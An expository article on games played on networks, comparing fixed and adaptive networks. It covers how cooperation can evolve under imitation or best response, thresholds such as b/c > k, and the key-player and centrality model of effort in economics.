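# Games on fixed networks and games in which players choose their links

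## What a game on a network is, and who controls the links

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In its simplest models of large groups, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and biologists call such a population well mixed. Real people deal mostly with a few others, such as relatives, colleagues and suppliers. In a game on a network, each player interacts only with certain others, and the pattern of these links is part of the model. Biologists use these games to study how cooperation evolves. Economists apply them to schooling, crime and the adoption of new products, and philosophers to the origin of conventions.

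In *Networks*, a survey of the economic work, Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016) describe "two distinct veins" of research. In one, researchers study which network forms when people choose their relationships by weighing costs and benefits. In the other, they take the network as given and study how people behave on it. Studies of formation mostly assume what each network is worth to its members, without working out how the members will act once they are in it. Studies of behaviour do not try to explain how the network formed. The question is what each approach explains about equilibria and stability, and what it leaves out.

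A *network* is a set of players together with a list of the pairs who interact. Each of these pairs shares a *link*. A player's *neighbours* are the players they share a link with, and a player's *degree* is their number of neighbours. In a complete network, every player has a link to every other player. On a circle, each player has two neighbours. In a star, one central player has a link to each of the others, who have no other links. The centre of a ten-player star therefore has degree nine, and everyone else has degree one.

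Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, define a game on a network as one in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions. Distant players can still affect each other indirectly. If Ann's best choice depends on Ben's, and Ben's on Cara's, a change in Cara's choice can change Ann's, even though the two are not linked.

### Two games

Much of the work on cooperation uses the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give a partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector does neither. The table shows what the player choosing the row receives.

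| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

Suppose that an hour spent checking a colleague's report saves the colleague three hours, so that c is 1 and b is 3. Two colleagues each gain 2 hours if they check each other's reports, and nothing if neither does. But each saves an hour by defecting, or refusing to help, whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

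On a network, a player normally takes the same action towards every neighbour. *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks* (2023) describes each pair as in effect playing twice, with each member once the donor and once the recipient. If cooperating gives a neighbour a benefit of 3 at a cost of c = 1, a player with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, gets a total of 3 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 5 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. Some models use these totals, including the one in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023). Others use the average per neighbour, as in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (Zhao, Zhou and Li, 2026). A cooperator's total cost rises with its number of neighbours, while its average cost is always c.

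The other standard example is the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau. It takes two hunters to catch a stag, while anyone can catch a rabbit alone. Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, use these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hunt rabbit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Neither hunter gains by switching alone if both hunt stag or if both hunt rabbit, so both outcomes are equilibria. The stag outcome is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium because it gives both hunters their highest payoff. The rabbit outcome is the *risk-dominant* one, which means that hunting rabbit is the better choice when the partner is equally likely to hunt either animal. Hunting stag then earns 0.5 on average, while hunting rabbit earns 0.75 for certain.

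Stag is the better choice only when the chance that the partner hunts stag exceeds three quarters. On a network, the same threshold applies to the share of neighbours who hunt stag, whatever the player's degree. A player with eight neighbours needs at least seven stag hunters among them before stag is strictly better. Jackson and Zenou call this threshold q. When q is above one half, as it is here, the action with the higher payoff is the riskier one.

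In the stag hunt, the action that looks generous can be a player's best reply, depending on the neighbours, but in the donation game it never is. A network can therefore help cooperation in the donation game only through something other than players choosing the best reply to their current neighbours. For example, players might copy one another, or lose partners when they defect.

### Who controls the links

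Consider an office in which people at adjacent desks can check each other's reports, on the terms above.

Suppose first that the firm assigned the desks years ago and nobody moves. An employee who sits beside a shirker can only keep helping or stop. This is a *fixed-network model*, in which players can change their behaviour but not the links between them.

If a manager redraws the seating plan every month by lot, people get new neighbours, but nothing they do affects whom they get. A helper may lose a good neighbour and a shirker may gain one. This is an *externally changing network*. In Su and colleagues' model, the probability of moving to a particular new network depends only on the current network, not on who is cooperating.

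Finally, suppose the employees can choose whom to sit with. A shirker may now end up alone, because others can give or withhold links in response to behaviour. This is an *adaptive-network model*, in which players themselves add or drop links, usually while also changing what they do.

Adaptive models differ on whether a link requires both players' consent. Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, require both players to agree before a link forms but let either one cut it. This rule fits friendships and business partnerships. In Skyrms and Pemantle's model, each agent decides every morning whom to visit, and the host cannot refuse.

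Su and colleagues chose to study the manager's lottery partly because they thought the answer for self-chosen links was too easy to guess, since cooperation should spread if cooperators can seek each other out and drop defectors. The lottery is also a useful control because it changes people's partners regardless of how anyone behaves. When people choose their own partners, the effect of changing partners is mixed with the effect of choosing them in response to behaviour.

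In an office, the people someone works with need not be the people whose success that person can observe. Zhao and colleagues therefore model two separate networks. One fixes who plays with whom. The other determines who can copy whom, and it changes over time according to recorded contacts in an office building, a high school and a village. Cooperation needed a lower ratio of benefit to cost when only the copying network changed than when neither did. In earlier models, where both networks changed together, frequent switching could suppress cooperation. So to understand how a changing network affects cooperation, one has to know whether the links that change carry payoffs or information.

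Skyrms and Pemantle give the usual answer that a modeller may treat links as fixed when they change much more slowly than behaviour does. This depends on the *time-scale ratio*, which is how fast links change compared with how fast behaviour changes. For example, if desks move once in ten years and working habits settle in weeks, a modeller can treat the desks as fixed.

### What "stable" means

Papers in this field constantly report that some state is stable, and they mean at least four different things by it.

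The most familiar is *Nash equilibrium*, a set of actions in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Two rabbit hunters are in a Nash equilibrium because if one of them switched to stag alone, that hunter's payoff would fall from 0.75 to 0.

Evolutionary biologists ask whether a behaviour that everyone shares can resist invasion by a rare alternative. Being a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows. Two players get 2 each if both choose action A, and 1 each otherwise. Everyone choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to A alone gains nothing. But that player also loses nothing, so a few A-players can drift in, and when two of them meet they earn more than anyone else. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if any rare alternative in a population that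 uses it either earns less or, if it earns the same, does worse once it starts meeting copies of itself.

In finite populations on networks, researchers usually replace this test with a comparison of two probabilities. Su and colleagues compute the chance that one cooperator, placed at random among defectors, eventually takes over the population, and the chance that one defector takes over a population of cooperators. If the first is larger, they say that selection favours cooperation. If payoffs made no difference, a newcomer's behaviour would take over a population of 100 about one time in 100. When payoffs matter only slightly, as these models commonly assume, both probabilities stay close to 1%, so "favoured" may mean only something like 1.1% against 0.9%.

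A third meaning concerns links. A network is *pairwise stable* if nobody gains by dropping a link and no unlinked pair would both agree to add one. Say that sitting together would be worth 2 to Ann and −1 to Ben. Then the two of them sitting apart is pairwise stable, however much Ann would like to move. (In Jackson and Wolinsky's exact definition, a link also forms if one player strictly gains and the other is indifferent.)

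Jackson and colleagues call Nash equilibrium a clumsy tool for links that need mutual consent. Suppose Ann and Ben would both gain from sitting together, but the link forms only if both ask. If neither asks, neither can gain by asking alone, so staying apart is a Nash equilibrium even though both want the link. Pairwise stability excludes this case because it lets the two of them form the link jointly. When players choose both actions and links, the two conditions can be combined. *Games on Endogenous Networks* (Sadler and Golub, 2021) builds its solution concepts from Nash equilibrium in actions and pairwise stability in links.

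In the last meaning, players occasionally *tremble*, choosing an action or a link at random by accident. A state is *stochastically stable* if it still occurs with positive long-run probability as the rate of trembles goes to zero. Take six hunters who all interact with one another and who reconsider one at a time. For any of them, stag is the better choice only if at least four of the other five hunt stag. Two mistakes are therefore enough to tip the group from all stag to all rabbit, while tipping it back takes four. If each mistake has a chance of one in a hundred, two together are roughly ten thousand times as likely as four, and the ratio grows without limit as mistakes become rarer, so only all-rabbit is stochastically stable. This result concerns the very long run, and Jackson and Zenou warn that in a large group the wait for enough simultaneous mistakes can be enormous.

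These tests can give different results for the same state. If six players all hunt stag, they are in a Nash equilibrium. They also resist invasion, because a lone rabbit hunter among them earns less than they do. But this state is not stochastically stable. So if cooperation is reported to be stable in one model but not in another, that may be because the papers used different tests.

### Players who copy and players who calculate

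Models also differ in what they assume a player does when the time comes to reconsider.

Some players imitate their neighbours. In Su and colleagues' model, a randomly chosen player copies one neighbour with a probability proportional to 1 + δu, where u is the neighbour's payoff and δ is a small number that sets how much payoffs matter. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the player has one cooperating neighbour who earns 5 and three defecting neighbours who earn 0. The chance of copying the cooperator is then 1.05/4.05, or 25.9%, compared with 25% if payoffs had no effect. The same formula describes reproduction, with neighbours competing to fill an empty place with their offspring, so biologists and students of social learning can use the same mathematics.

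The other kind of player picks a *best response*, the action with the highest payoff given what the neighbours are doing now. Researchers call this *myopic* best response because the player does not consider how the neighbours will react. In the imitator's position above, with one cooperator among four neighbours, a best responder would get −1 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects.

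An imitator can end up cooperating because it copies a cooperator with a high payoff, even though that payoff came from the cooperator's neighbours, whom the imitator may not share. Best responders do not make this error, and in the donation game they never cooperate on a fixed network, whatever its shape. Unlike imitators, who need someone to copy, they can also revive an action that has died out.

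In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) simulated the full range of symmetric two-action games on lattices, random networks and networks with a few highly connected players. The type of network had a large effect when players used imitation. When they used best response and half of them cooperated at the start, it had almost no effect, and the results matched those of a well-mixed population. Under best response, the exception was coordination games like the stag hunt, played on lattices with a different initial share of cooperators.

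They also reran two earlier studies of the snowdrift game that had seemed to conflict. In this game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather the other shovelled, though shovelling alone beats staying put. Hauert and Doebeli, whose players imitated, found less cooperation on a lattice than in a well-mixed population. Sysi-Aho and coworkers used the same lattice and payoffs and changed only the rule, to best response, and cooperation survived even when its cost came close to its benefit. Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, added a safe third option to this game, solving the problem alone. Best responders with few neighbours often cooperated less than those with many, whereas in an earlier simulation with imitators, a network had widened the conditions under which cooperators survive.

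To assess the claim that networks promote cooperation, a reader therefore has to know how the players make decisions. The same is true of comparisons between fixed and adaptive networks. Much of the biological work on fixed networks assumes that players imitate others, while economists who study link formation typically assume that players weigh the costs and benefits of each link. Results from the two literatures therefore probably differ in how players make decisions, as well as in whether they choose their links.

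## How a fixed network can let cooperation spread

When everyone meets everyone, a cooperator in the donation game always earns less than a defector. If a fraction x of a large population cooperates, cooperators and defectors both receive xb on average from a partner, but only cooperators lose c. Cooperators therefore die out whatever their initial share (Hauert 2007, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*). In a finite population of size N, a single cooperator can take over by luck, but its chance of doing so is less than 1/N, the chance it would have if payoffs made no difference.

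### Clusters on a grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed the players of a prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. Each player interacted only with its four or eight immediate neighbours, and cooperators survived. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* describes this as the pioneering work on networks and cooperation.

Cooperators survive on a fixed network by forming clusters. An example is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 on a grid where each player has four neighbours. All players update at once, each copying whoever earned most among its neighbours and itself. At the start, a large square block of cooperators is surrounded by defectors. A cooperator on a straight edge of the block has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 3 − 4 = 5. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 3, so it switches to cooperation and the block grows.

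At a corner of the block, a cooperator has only two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, so the defectors beside it, who earn 3, keep defecting. A ragged edge is even worse for cooperators, because a defector in a notch may touch three of them and earn 9, more than any cooperator can earn, and all three then copy it. EvoLudo, an online collection of simulations, also shows that clusters can expand along straight boundaries but are vulnerable at corners and along ragged ones.

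The advantage of clustering can be small. Hauert simulated a 100 by 100 grid of players. Each player compared itself with one random neighbour and, if the neighbour had done better, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperators persisted only when the benefit was more than about 14 times the cost.

Under this rule, a single cooperator's chance of taking over the whole population stays below 1/N however large the benefit. Yet cooperators on a grid can coexist with defectors for arbitrarily long times, so a study of whether cooperation persists does not show whether its takeover is favoured, or vice versa.

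### The rule that b/c must exceed k

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied takeover. Their players occupy a network in which everyone has the same degree k. The main version of the model uses *death-birth updating*, which works as follows:

1. Every player plays the game with all k neighbours and adds up the payoffs.
2. A random player dies.
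3. The dead player's neighbours compete for the empty place, and each one's chance of filling it is proportional to its fitness, which is the 1 + δu of Su and colleagues' model.
4. The newcomer inherits the behaviour of the neighbour who won, and the next round begins.

As in that model, the same steps also describe people who copy their neighbours.

When the population is large and payoffs matter only slightly, selection favours cooperation if b/c is greater than k. If each player has four neighbours, a cooperative act must be worth more than four times its cost. The office workers who spend one hour to save a colleague three would each need fewer than three neighbours. If they sat in a circle, each would have two.

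The k comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same empty place. Both had the dead player as a neighbour, so whatever it gave them cancels out, and any difference in the benefits they received must come from their other k − 1 neighbours. Because players copy their neighbours, linked players often inherited their behaviour from the same source, so a cooperator tends to have more cooperating neighbours than a defector does.

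Hauert's derivation gives the size of this difference. Suppose that k is 4 and half of the population cooperates. On average, two of the cooperator's three other neighbours then cooperate, compared with one of the defector's three. The cooperator's payoff is 2b − 4c and the defector's is b, so the cooperator does better if b > 4c. In general, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour on average, whatever the degree and the share of cooperators. It therefore gains one extra b but loses c for each of its k neighbours.

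More neighbours therefore make cooperation harder, since the bill grows with the degree while the advantage in company stays at one person.

Ohtsuki and colleagues obtained the rule by *pair approximation*, a method that tracks how often linked players use the same strategy and estimates everything about larger groups from those pairs. It ignores loops in the network, such as two of Ann's neighbours also being neighbours of each other, although grids contain many loops. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) calls the original calculation clever but nonrigorous, and gives a proof for networks in which every player has the same number of links. In the simulations that Hauert reports, with 100 players, the rule was a good predictor, but cooperation needed slightly more benefit than the rule predicted.

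Part of this gap comes from the size of the population. For N players with k neighbours each, the exact threshold under weak selection is

(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

With N = 100 and k = 4, the threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26. With 10,000 players it is 4.002, so the simple rule is nearly exact, but with ten players of degree four it is 16. In the population of 100, adding links raises the threshold to 12.25 at k = 10 and to 196 at k = 40. Once each player is linked to half the population, the denominator reaches zero, and no benefit is large enough.

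### From equal degrees to any network

Real networks rarely give everyone the same number of neighbours. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, solved the problem for every network, including those in which some links are stronger than others. A link's strength, or weight, sets both how often two players interact and how likely one is to copy the other. Payoffs here are averages per interaction, which affects the threshold only when players' degrees vary.

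Their method traces behaviour back to its source, at first assuming that payoffs make no difference. Ann copied her present behaviour from a random neighbour, who copied it from one of their own neighbours, and so on. Traced backwards, this line of descent is a *random walk*, a path that moves at each step to a random neighbour. Ben has such a line too, and the two lines meet at the person from whom both inherited their behaviour. If the lines usually meet soon, Ann and Ben will usually behave alike. Allen and colleagues prove that the expected meeting time of two such walks equals the expected total time the two players spend behaving differently, from the arrival of a newcomer until one behaviour has taken over.

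Now take a random walk of n steps and write t₁, t₂ and t₃ for the average meeting time of two lines that start from its two ends, when n is one, two or three. (The walk's starting point is a random player, with better-connected players proportionally more likely.) The result is

(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

Each term comes from comparing a cooperator with a rival two steps away, because two neighbours of the same empty place are two steps apart. The cooperator and the rival behave differently for a time t₂, during which only the cooperator bears the cost c. The cooperator's neighbours are one step from the cooperator and the rival's are three, so the cooperator has cooperating neighbours for longer than the rival does, by t₃ − t₁. Selection favours cooperation when b(t₃ − t₁) exceeds ct₂.

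*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the meeting times for N players with k neighbours each as t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. For 100 players with four neighbours each, these are 99, 98 and 122. The cooperator bears the cost for 98 extra units of time and has more cooperative neighbours for 23, which gives 98/23, as in the earlier example. For an irregular network, a computer finds the meeting times by solving one linear equation for each pair of players, or 4,950 equations for 100 players.

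The formula also shows that cooperation can never succeed on some networks. On a star, a random walk alternates between the centre and the outer players, so walks of one and three steps from the same player both end at the centre or both end at an outer player. This makes t₃ equal to t₁, which means that a cooperator's neighbours are no more likely to cooperate than its rival's neighbours, and the threshold is infinite. Joining the centres of two large stars with a single link lowers the threshold to 2.5.

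Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million computer-generated networks of 100 to 150 players, all with links of equal strength. In 71% of them, selection favoured cooperation if the benefit was large enough. In these networks, the threshold was always above the average degree, but it varied considerably among networks with the same average. Even a list of every player's degree does not determine the threshold, since the researchers found six-player networks with identical lists and different thresholds. Where the threshold was negative, selection could instead favour spite, meaning paying a cost to harm a neighbour.

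### Strong ties between pairs

Suppose Ann picks a neighbour to interact with, choosing in proportion to the strength of each link, and that neighbour then picks in the same way. Let p be the average chance that the neighbour picks Ann. Allen and colleagues show that the threshold is 1/p for large networks in which no single player is too prominent, so networks with a higher p help cooperation more. If everyone has k equally strong links, p is 1/k and the threshold is k, as before.

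Unequal links can raise p without removing anyone's neighbours. Suppose each player has four neighbours but interacts nine times as often with one of them, a mutual best partner, as with each of the others. In a large population, the threshold falls from 4 to about 1.7. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, call a number like this the *effective degree*. By this measure, a person who spends three quarters of their time with one partner has fewer than two neighbours. As the main link grows stronger still, the threshold approaches 1, where selection favours any cooperative act whose benefit exceeds its cost.

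The same paper of 2016 has a formula for populations that consist of equal groups, with equally strong links inside each group and very weak links between groups. For 40 players it gives these thresholds:

| Groups | Players in each | Required b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 361 |
| 4 | 10 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |

Dividing the population into two groups hardly helps cooperation, because everyone still meets everyone else in their group and cooperators support the people they compete with. Dividing it into many small groups helps much more. These figures are limits for vanishingly weak links between groups, and a population this divided would take a very long time to settle on one behaviour.

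How researchers record a network can change what they conclude from it. Allen and colleagues examined records of associations among Grevy's zebras and among Asiatic wild asses. When they counted every association ever observed as a link of equal strength, both networks were so dense that they behaved like well-mixed populations. Both networks could promote cooperation when the researchers instead gave most of the weight to associations that were more frequent than expected by chance. A field study that records only whether two animals ever met may therefore miss the differences in link strength that matter most for cooperation.

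### When the order of events changes

All of these results assume that a player dies first and its neighbours then compete to replace it. Under *birth-death updating*, a player first reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour.

This reversal removes the advantage. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* shows that under birth-death updating and weak selection, cooperation is never favoured on a network in which every player's links have the same total strength. The condition for success is the same as in a well-mixed population, because a cooperator's neighbours are now its direct competitors. If Ann helps Ben, he is more likely to reproduce, and his offspring may replace her. Under death-birth updating, Ann competes mostly with people two steps away, whom she does not help.

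Real people may fall somewhere between the two rules. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, let the person who reconsiders compare the neighbours' payoffs with their own, and varied how much weight their own payoff gets. The more weight it got, the higher the threshold for cooperation, and past a tipping point no benefit was large enough.

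Allen and colleagues defend death-birth updating as a natural description of social learning, in which a person decides at a random moment to reconsider their behaviour and then looks at how their neighbours are doing. That seems reasonable for someone who has just started a job and has no results of their own. But most people who consider changing their behaviour know how well it has served them and probably take that into account. For them, b/c > k looks more like a best case than a typical one. Experimenters have since tested the rule with human players.

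Switching from death-birth to birth-death updating removes the prospect of cooperators taking over, but they can still coexist with defectors. On Hauert's grid, the two coexisted under birth-death updating in nearly the same range of payoffs as under the original copying rule, and death-birth updating widened that range.

### When neighbours do better by differing

Clusters help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma because a cooperator always gains from cooperating neighbours, while defectors gain nothing from one another. In the snowdrift game, a lone shoveller gets b − c and two shovellers split the cost, and a player does best by doing the opposite of its partner.

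This lets both behaviours persist without any network. In a large well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c), b is the benefit of getting home and c is the cost of clearing the road. If c is about 82% of b, r is 0.7 and 30% of the drivers shovel.

On a grid with four neighbours each, the same drivers stop shovelling altogether once r passes about 0.68, in the simulations that Hauert describes. Hauert and Doebeli (2004) found that a grid reduced cooperation at all but small values of r. The incentive to differ from one's neighbours breaks up compact clusters, so cooperators form thin branching filaments, and nearly every cooperator borders on defectors who profit from its work. A cooperator with no cooperating neighbours collects b − c from each of four partners, while each partner gets the full b from it. When 4(b − c) is less than b, the lone cooperator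 earns less than the neighbours who exploit it, so they have no reason to copy it.

Here too, the effect of spatial structure depends on the copying rule. The harm to cooperation was weaker in simulations where individuals reproduced in proportion to their fitness, and it almost vanished with death-birth updating. So Hauert and Doebeli's result refutes the claim that spatial structure always promotes cooperation, but it does not show that structure is harmful in every snowdrift game.

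A pair of people may also face different games at different times. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, study players whose game changes for external reasons. Their example is the corn market, where buyers have more bargaining power after the summer harvest and sellers have more in winter. Each player has k neighbours and the population uses death-birth updating. They scale every game so that mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1 and mutual defection gives 0, then measure how much a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating, both against a cooperator and against a defector. A single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector if these two gains, averaged over the games, add up to less than 2/(k − 1).

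In a donation game both temptations equal c/(b − c), and the condition becomes b/c > k. With a mixture of games, those with a high b/c can compensate for those with a low one. Suppose k is 4 and half of the interactions have a b/c of 3, too low for cooperation, while the other half have a b/c of 9. Both temptations are 0.5 in the first game and 0.125 in the second, so each averages 0.3125 and their sum is 0.625. This is just under the limit of 0.667, so selection favours cooperation overall.

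Pi and colleagues used pair approximation, as Ohtsuki and colleagues had twenty years earlier, so their conditions apply to large networks in which every player has the same number of links. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the meeting-time method, which allows links of different strengths, to games that change.

### How weak selection has to be

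The exact thresholds hold when payoffs have only a slight effect on who gets copied, an assumption that also simplifies the mathematics. If payoffs can have an effect of any size, there is no efficient general method for finding which behaviour a given network favours unless P equals NP, a conjecture in computer science that most experts expect to be false.

Allen and colleagues tested how widely the formula applies by simulating several kinds of irregular network with 100 players. Cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5%, a figure biologists had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The calculated thresholds remained highly accurate. Weak selection may therefore be a fair description of how small habits and minor favours spread. It is a poor description of behaviour that decides whether someone keeps a job or a business survives, because people in that position have strong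 reasons to copy whoever is doing well.

### Uneven numbers of neighbours

Strong selection can reverse the effect of a network's shape. Many social networks have a few highly connected hubs and a large number of people with only a few links. Santos and Pacheco (2005) found that such uneven networks greatly increased the survival of cooperation. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* notes that this result applies under strong selection, when the game alone determines fitness.

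A hub can help cooperation spread when players compare total payoffs. Suppose b is 3 and c is 1. A cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, 15 of whom cooperate, earns 45 − 20 = 25, while a defector with four neighbours can earn at most 12. The hub's neighbours therefore tend to copy it, and it earns more as more of them do so. A defecting hub in the same position starts with 45, but its payoff falls towards zero as its neighbours copy it, so it loses its influence over them.

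If players instead compare average payoffs per neighbour, the hub's advantage can disappear. The cooperating hub then earns 25/20 = 1.25, less than the 1.5 earned by a defector with four neighbours, two of whom cooperate.

Under weak selection, with average payoffs and death-birth updating, uneven degrees hinder cooperation. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, compared four types of network with 100 players and an average of about four neighbours. The threshold for cooperation rose steadily from the network in which everyone had the same degree to the one with pronounced hubs. This does not contradict Santos and Pacheco, whose model differs in both the strength of selection and the way players count their payoffs. But it means that whether hubs help cooperation depends on how players judge success.

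Wang and colleagues then asked whether changing the strength of the links, while leaving the links themselves in place, could undo the harm. They derived an approximate threshold that is easier to interpret than one in terms of meeting times:

(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2η) / (Np − 2η).

As before, p is an average chance that a choice of partner is returned, and η measures how unevenly total link strength is spread across the players. When every player has the same total, η equals 1 and the formula gives the exact threshold for equal degrees. In tests on networks of 10 to 100 players with randomly varying link strengths, the approximation was within about 5% of the exact value overall, though it was less reliable for the smallest networks.

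The formula suggests raising p. Strengthening links between people with few other neighbours does this, because they are the most likely to choose each other back. Wang and colleagues therefore made each link's strength inversely proportional to the product of the two players' degrees. A link between two people with two neighbours each becomes a hundred times as strong as one between two hubs with 20 neighbours each.

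With these strengths, the order of the four networks reversed, so those with the most uneven degrees now supported cooperation best. Among nearly 30,000 computer-generated networks, the share in which cooperation was possible at some benefit rose from 79% to 87%. The threshold also fell in all 13 real networks examined, including Facebook friendships, email contacts and scientific collaborations.

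Reweighting the links in a karate club with 34 members and 77 links, a standard test case in network research, lowered the threshold for cooperation from 7.35 to 3.68. That is below even the 4.5 or so that the rule for equal links would require if every member had the average number of neighbours. Most of the improvement came from members with few links, who formed cooperating pairs at the edge of the club, while pairs of hubs seldom cooperated.

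## How a fixed network determines individual effort

In the models of cooperation above, the network mattered because players copied their neighbours. Best responders always defect in the donation game, whatever the network. But in many activities the return on a person's effort depends on how hard their neighbours work. An hour of study may be worth more to a student whose friends are studying too. A farmer may have less reason to test a new seed if the farmer next door has already tested it. In both cases the shape of the network affects what a best responder does.

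Economists call efforts *strategic complements* if more effort by one player makes a neighbour want to do more, as with the students. They are *strategic substitutes* if it makes the neighbour want to do less, as with the farmers.

### When effort encourages effort

The standard model of complements comes from Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*. Each player i chooses an effort sᵢ of zero or more. In the simplest version, the payoff is

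sᵢ − sᵢ²/2 + α sᵢ Σ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over i's neighbours. The first term is the benefit of i's own effort and the second is its cost, which climbs faster and faster. The third is the extra benefit i gets when neighbours work too, and α sets how large it is. Economists call this the *linear-quadratic game*.

Player i's marginal benefit from effort is 1 + α Σ sⱼ, and the marginal cost is sᵢ. The best response makes the two equal, so sᵢ = 1 + α Σ sⱼ, which is 1 for a player with no neighbours.

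Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are in a line with Ben in the middle, and α is 0.25. Ann and Cara each choose 1 plus a quarter of Ben's effort, and Ben chooses 1 plus a quarter of their combined effort. The only efforts that satisfy all three conditions are 12/7 (about 1.71) for Ben and 10/7 (about 1.43) for each of the others. If Ann and Cara are also linked, the line becomes a triangle and everyone chooses 2. Ben's effort rises too because both his neighbours now work harder, although he has the same two neighbours as before.

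For a network of any size, let G be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked players and a 0 everywhere else. Write s for the list of efforts and **1** for a list of ones. The best responses are then s = **1** + αGs, and solving for s gives

s = (I − αG)⁻¹ **1** = **1** + αG**1** + α²G²**1** + …,

where I is the identity matrix. The terms on the right count *walks*, which are routes along the links that may visit the same player more than once. Each walk is discounted by a factor of α for every link in it. From Ben's position there are two walks of one link, two of two links (to Ann and back, or to Cara and back) and four of three links. His effort is therefore 1 + 2/4 + 2/16 + 4/64 + …, which adds up to 12/7.

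Sociologists already used this count as an index of a person's influence or power. It is called *Bonacich centrality*, after Phillip Bonacich, who proposed it in 1987. Ballester and colleagues proved that each player's effort in equilibrium equals this count.

Players can reach this equilibrium without knowing the network. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) models a process in which everyone responds in each period to what their neighbours did in the last one. If all three players in the line start at 1, Ben moves to 1.5, then 1.625, then 1.6875, approaching 12/7. Each round adds the contribution of walks one link longer.

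The sum is finite only if the discounting is faster than the growth in the number of walks as they get longer. The largest eigenvalue of G measures that growth, so the exact condition is that α times this eigenvalue is below 1. The game then has exactly one equilibrium. The eigenvalue is √2 for the line and 2 for the triangle, so α must be below about 0.71 in the line and below 0.5 in the triangle. At α = 0.6, the line has an equilibrium but the triangle does not, because if everyone in the triangle works one unit harder, everyone's best response rises by 1.2 units, so effort keeps rising without limit.

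Real effort has a ceiling, since nobody can study for more than 24 hours a day. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, show that a ceiling guarantees an equilibrium however strong the feedback is, and they report a later proof that the equilibrium is unique when efforts are complements. But players at the ceiling all do the same amount, so their efforts no longer reflect differences in centrality.

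The full 2006 model also allows for competition among all players, linked or not. Criminals, for example, may learn from their friends while competing with every other criminal for victims. This competition reduces everyone's effort by the same factor, so each player's share of total effort is still proportional to their centrality.

Players in this game work too little, because they ignore what their effort is worth to their neighbours. In the line, the total payoff would be highest, at 5, if Ben chose 4 and the others 3, but in equilibrium it is only about 3.5. Golub gives a formula for the largest possible ratio of the highest total payoff to the equilibrium total when all players have the same costs and links work equally in both directions. If ρ is α times the largest eigenvalue, this ratio is (1 − ρ)²/(1 − 2ρ), or 1.43 for the line. In the triangle, ρ is exactly one half, so the formula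 divides by zero. If all three players choose the same effort s, each gets a payoff of s, so without a ceiling on effort they could always raise their payoffs by all working harder.

### Whom to remove

If effort means crime, a government may want to know whose removal would reduce it most. Ballester and colleagues call this person the *key player*. Removing someone eliminates their own effort and also every walk that passed through them, so everyone who remains does less. They prove that the total falls by

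bᵢ²/mᵢᵢ,

where bᵢ is the player's centrality and mᵢᵢ is the discounted number of walks that start and end at that player, including the walk of no links.

In the line, removing Ben leaves two isolated people who choose 1 each, so total effort falls from 4.57 to 2. Removing Ann leaves a linked pair who choose 4/3 each, for a total of 2.67. Ben is both the key player and the hardest worker, but the key player is not always the hardest worker. Ballester and colleagues give an example with two groups of five people, in which everyone is linked to everyone else in their group. An eleventh person is linked to two members of each group. The table shows the results for α = 0.2.

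| Player | Effort | Fall in total effort if removed |
|---|---|---|
| The connecting person | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| One of their four contacts | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Anyone else | 7.78 | 32.67 |

At α = 0.2, the contacts work hardest, but the connecting person is the key player. The best pair to remove does not include the connecting person, so a planner who starts by removing the best single target cannot find that pair. At α = 0.1, long walks count for less, and a contact becomes the key player.

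A planner who instead wants to encourage effort may need to target a different player. Golub shows that a slight rise in one player's own return raises total effort in proportion to that player's centrality. At α = 0.2, a small subsidy raises total effort most if it goes to one of the contacts, even though losing the connecting person would reduce total effort most.

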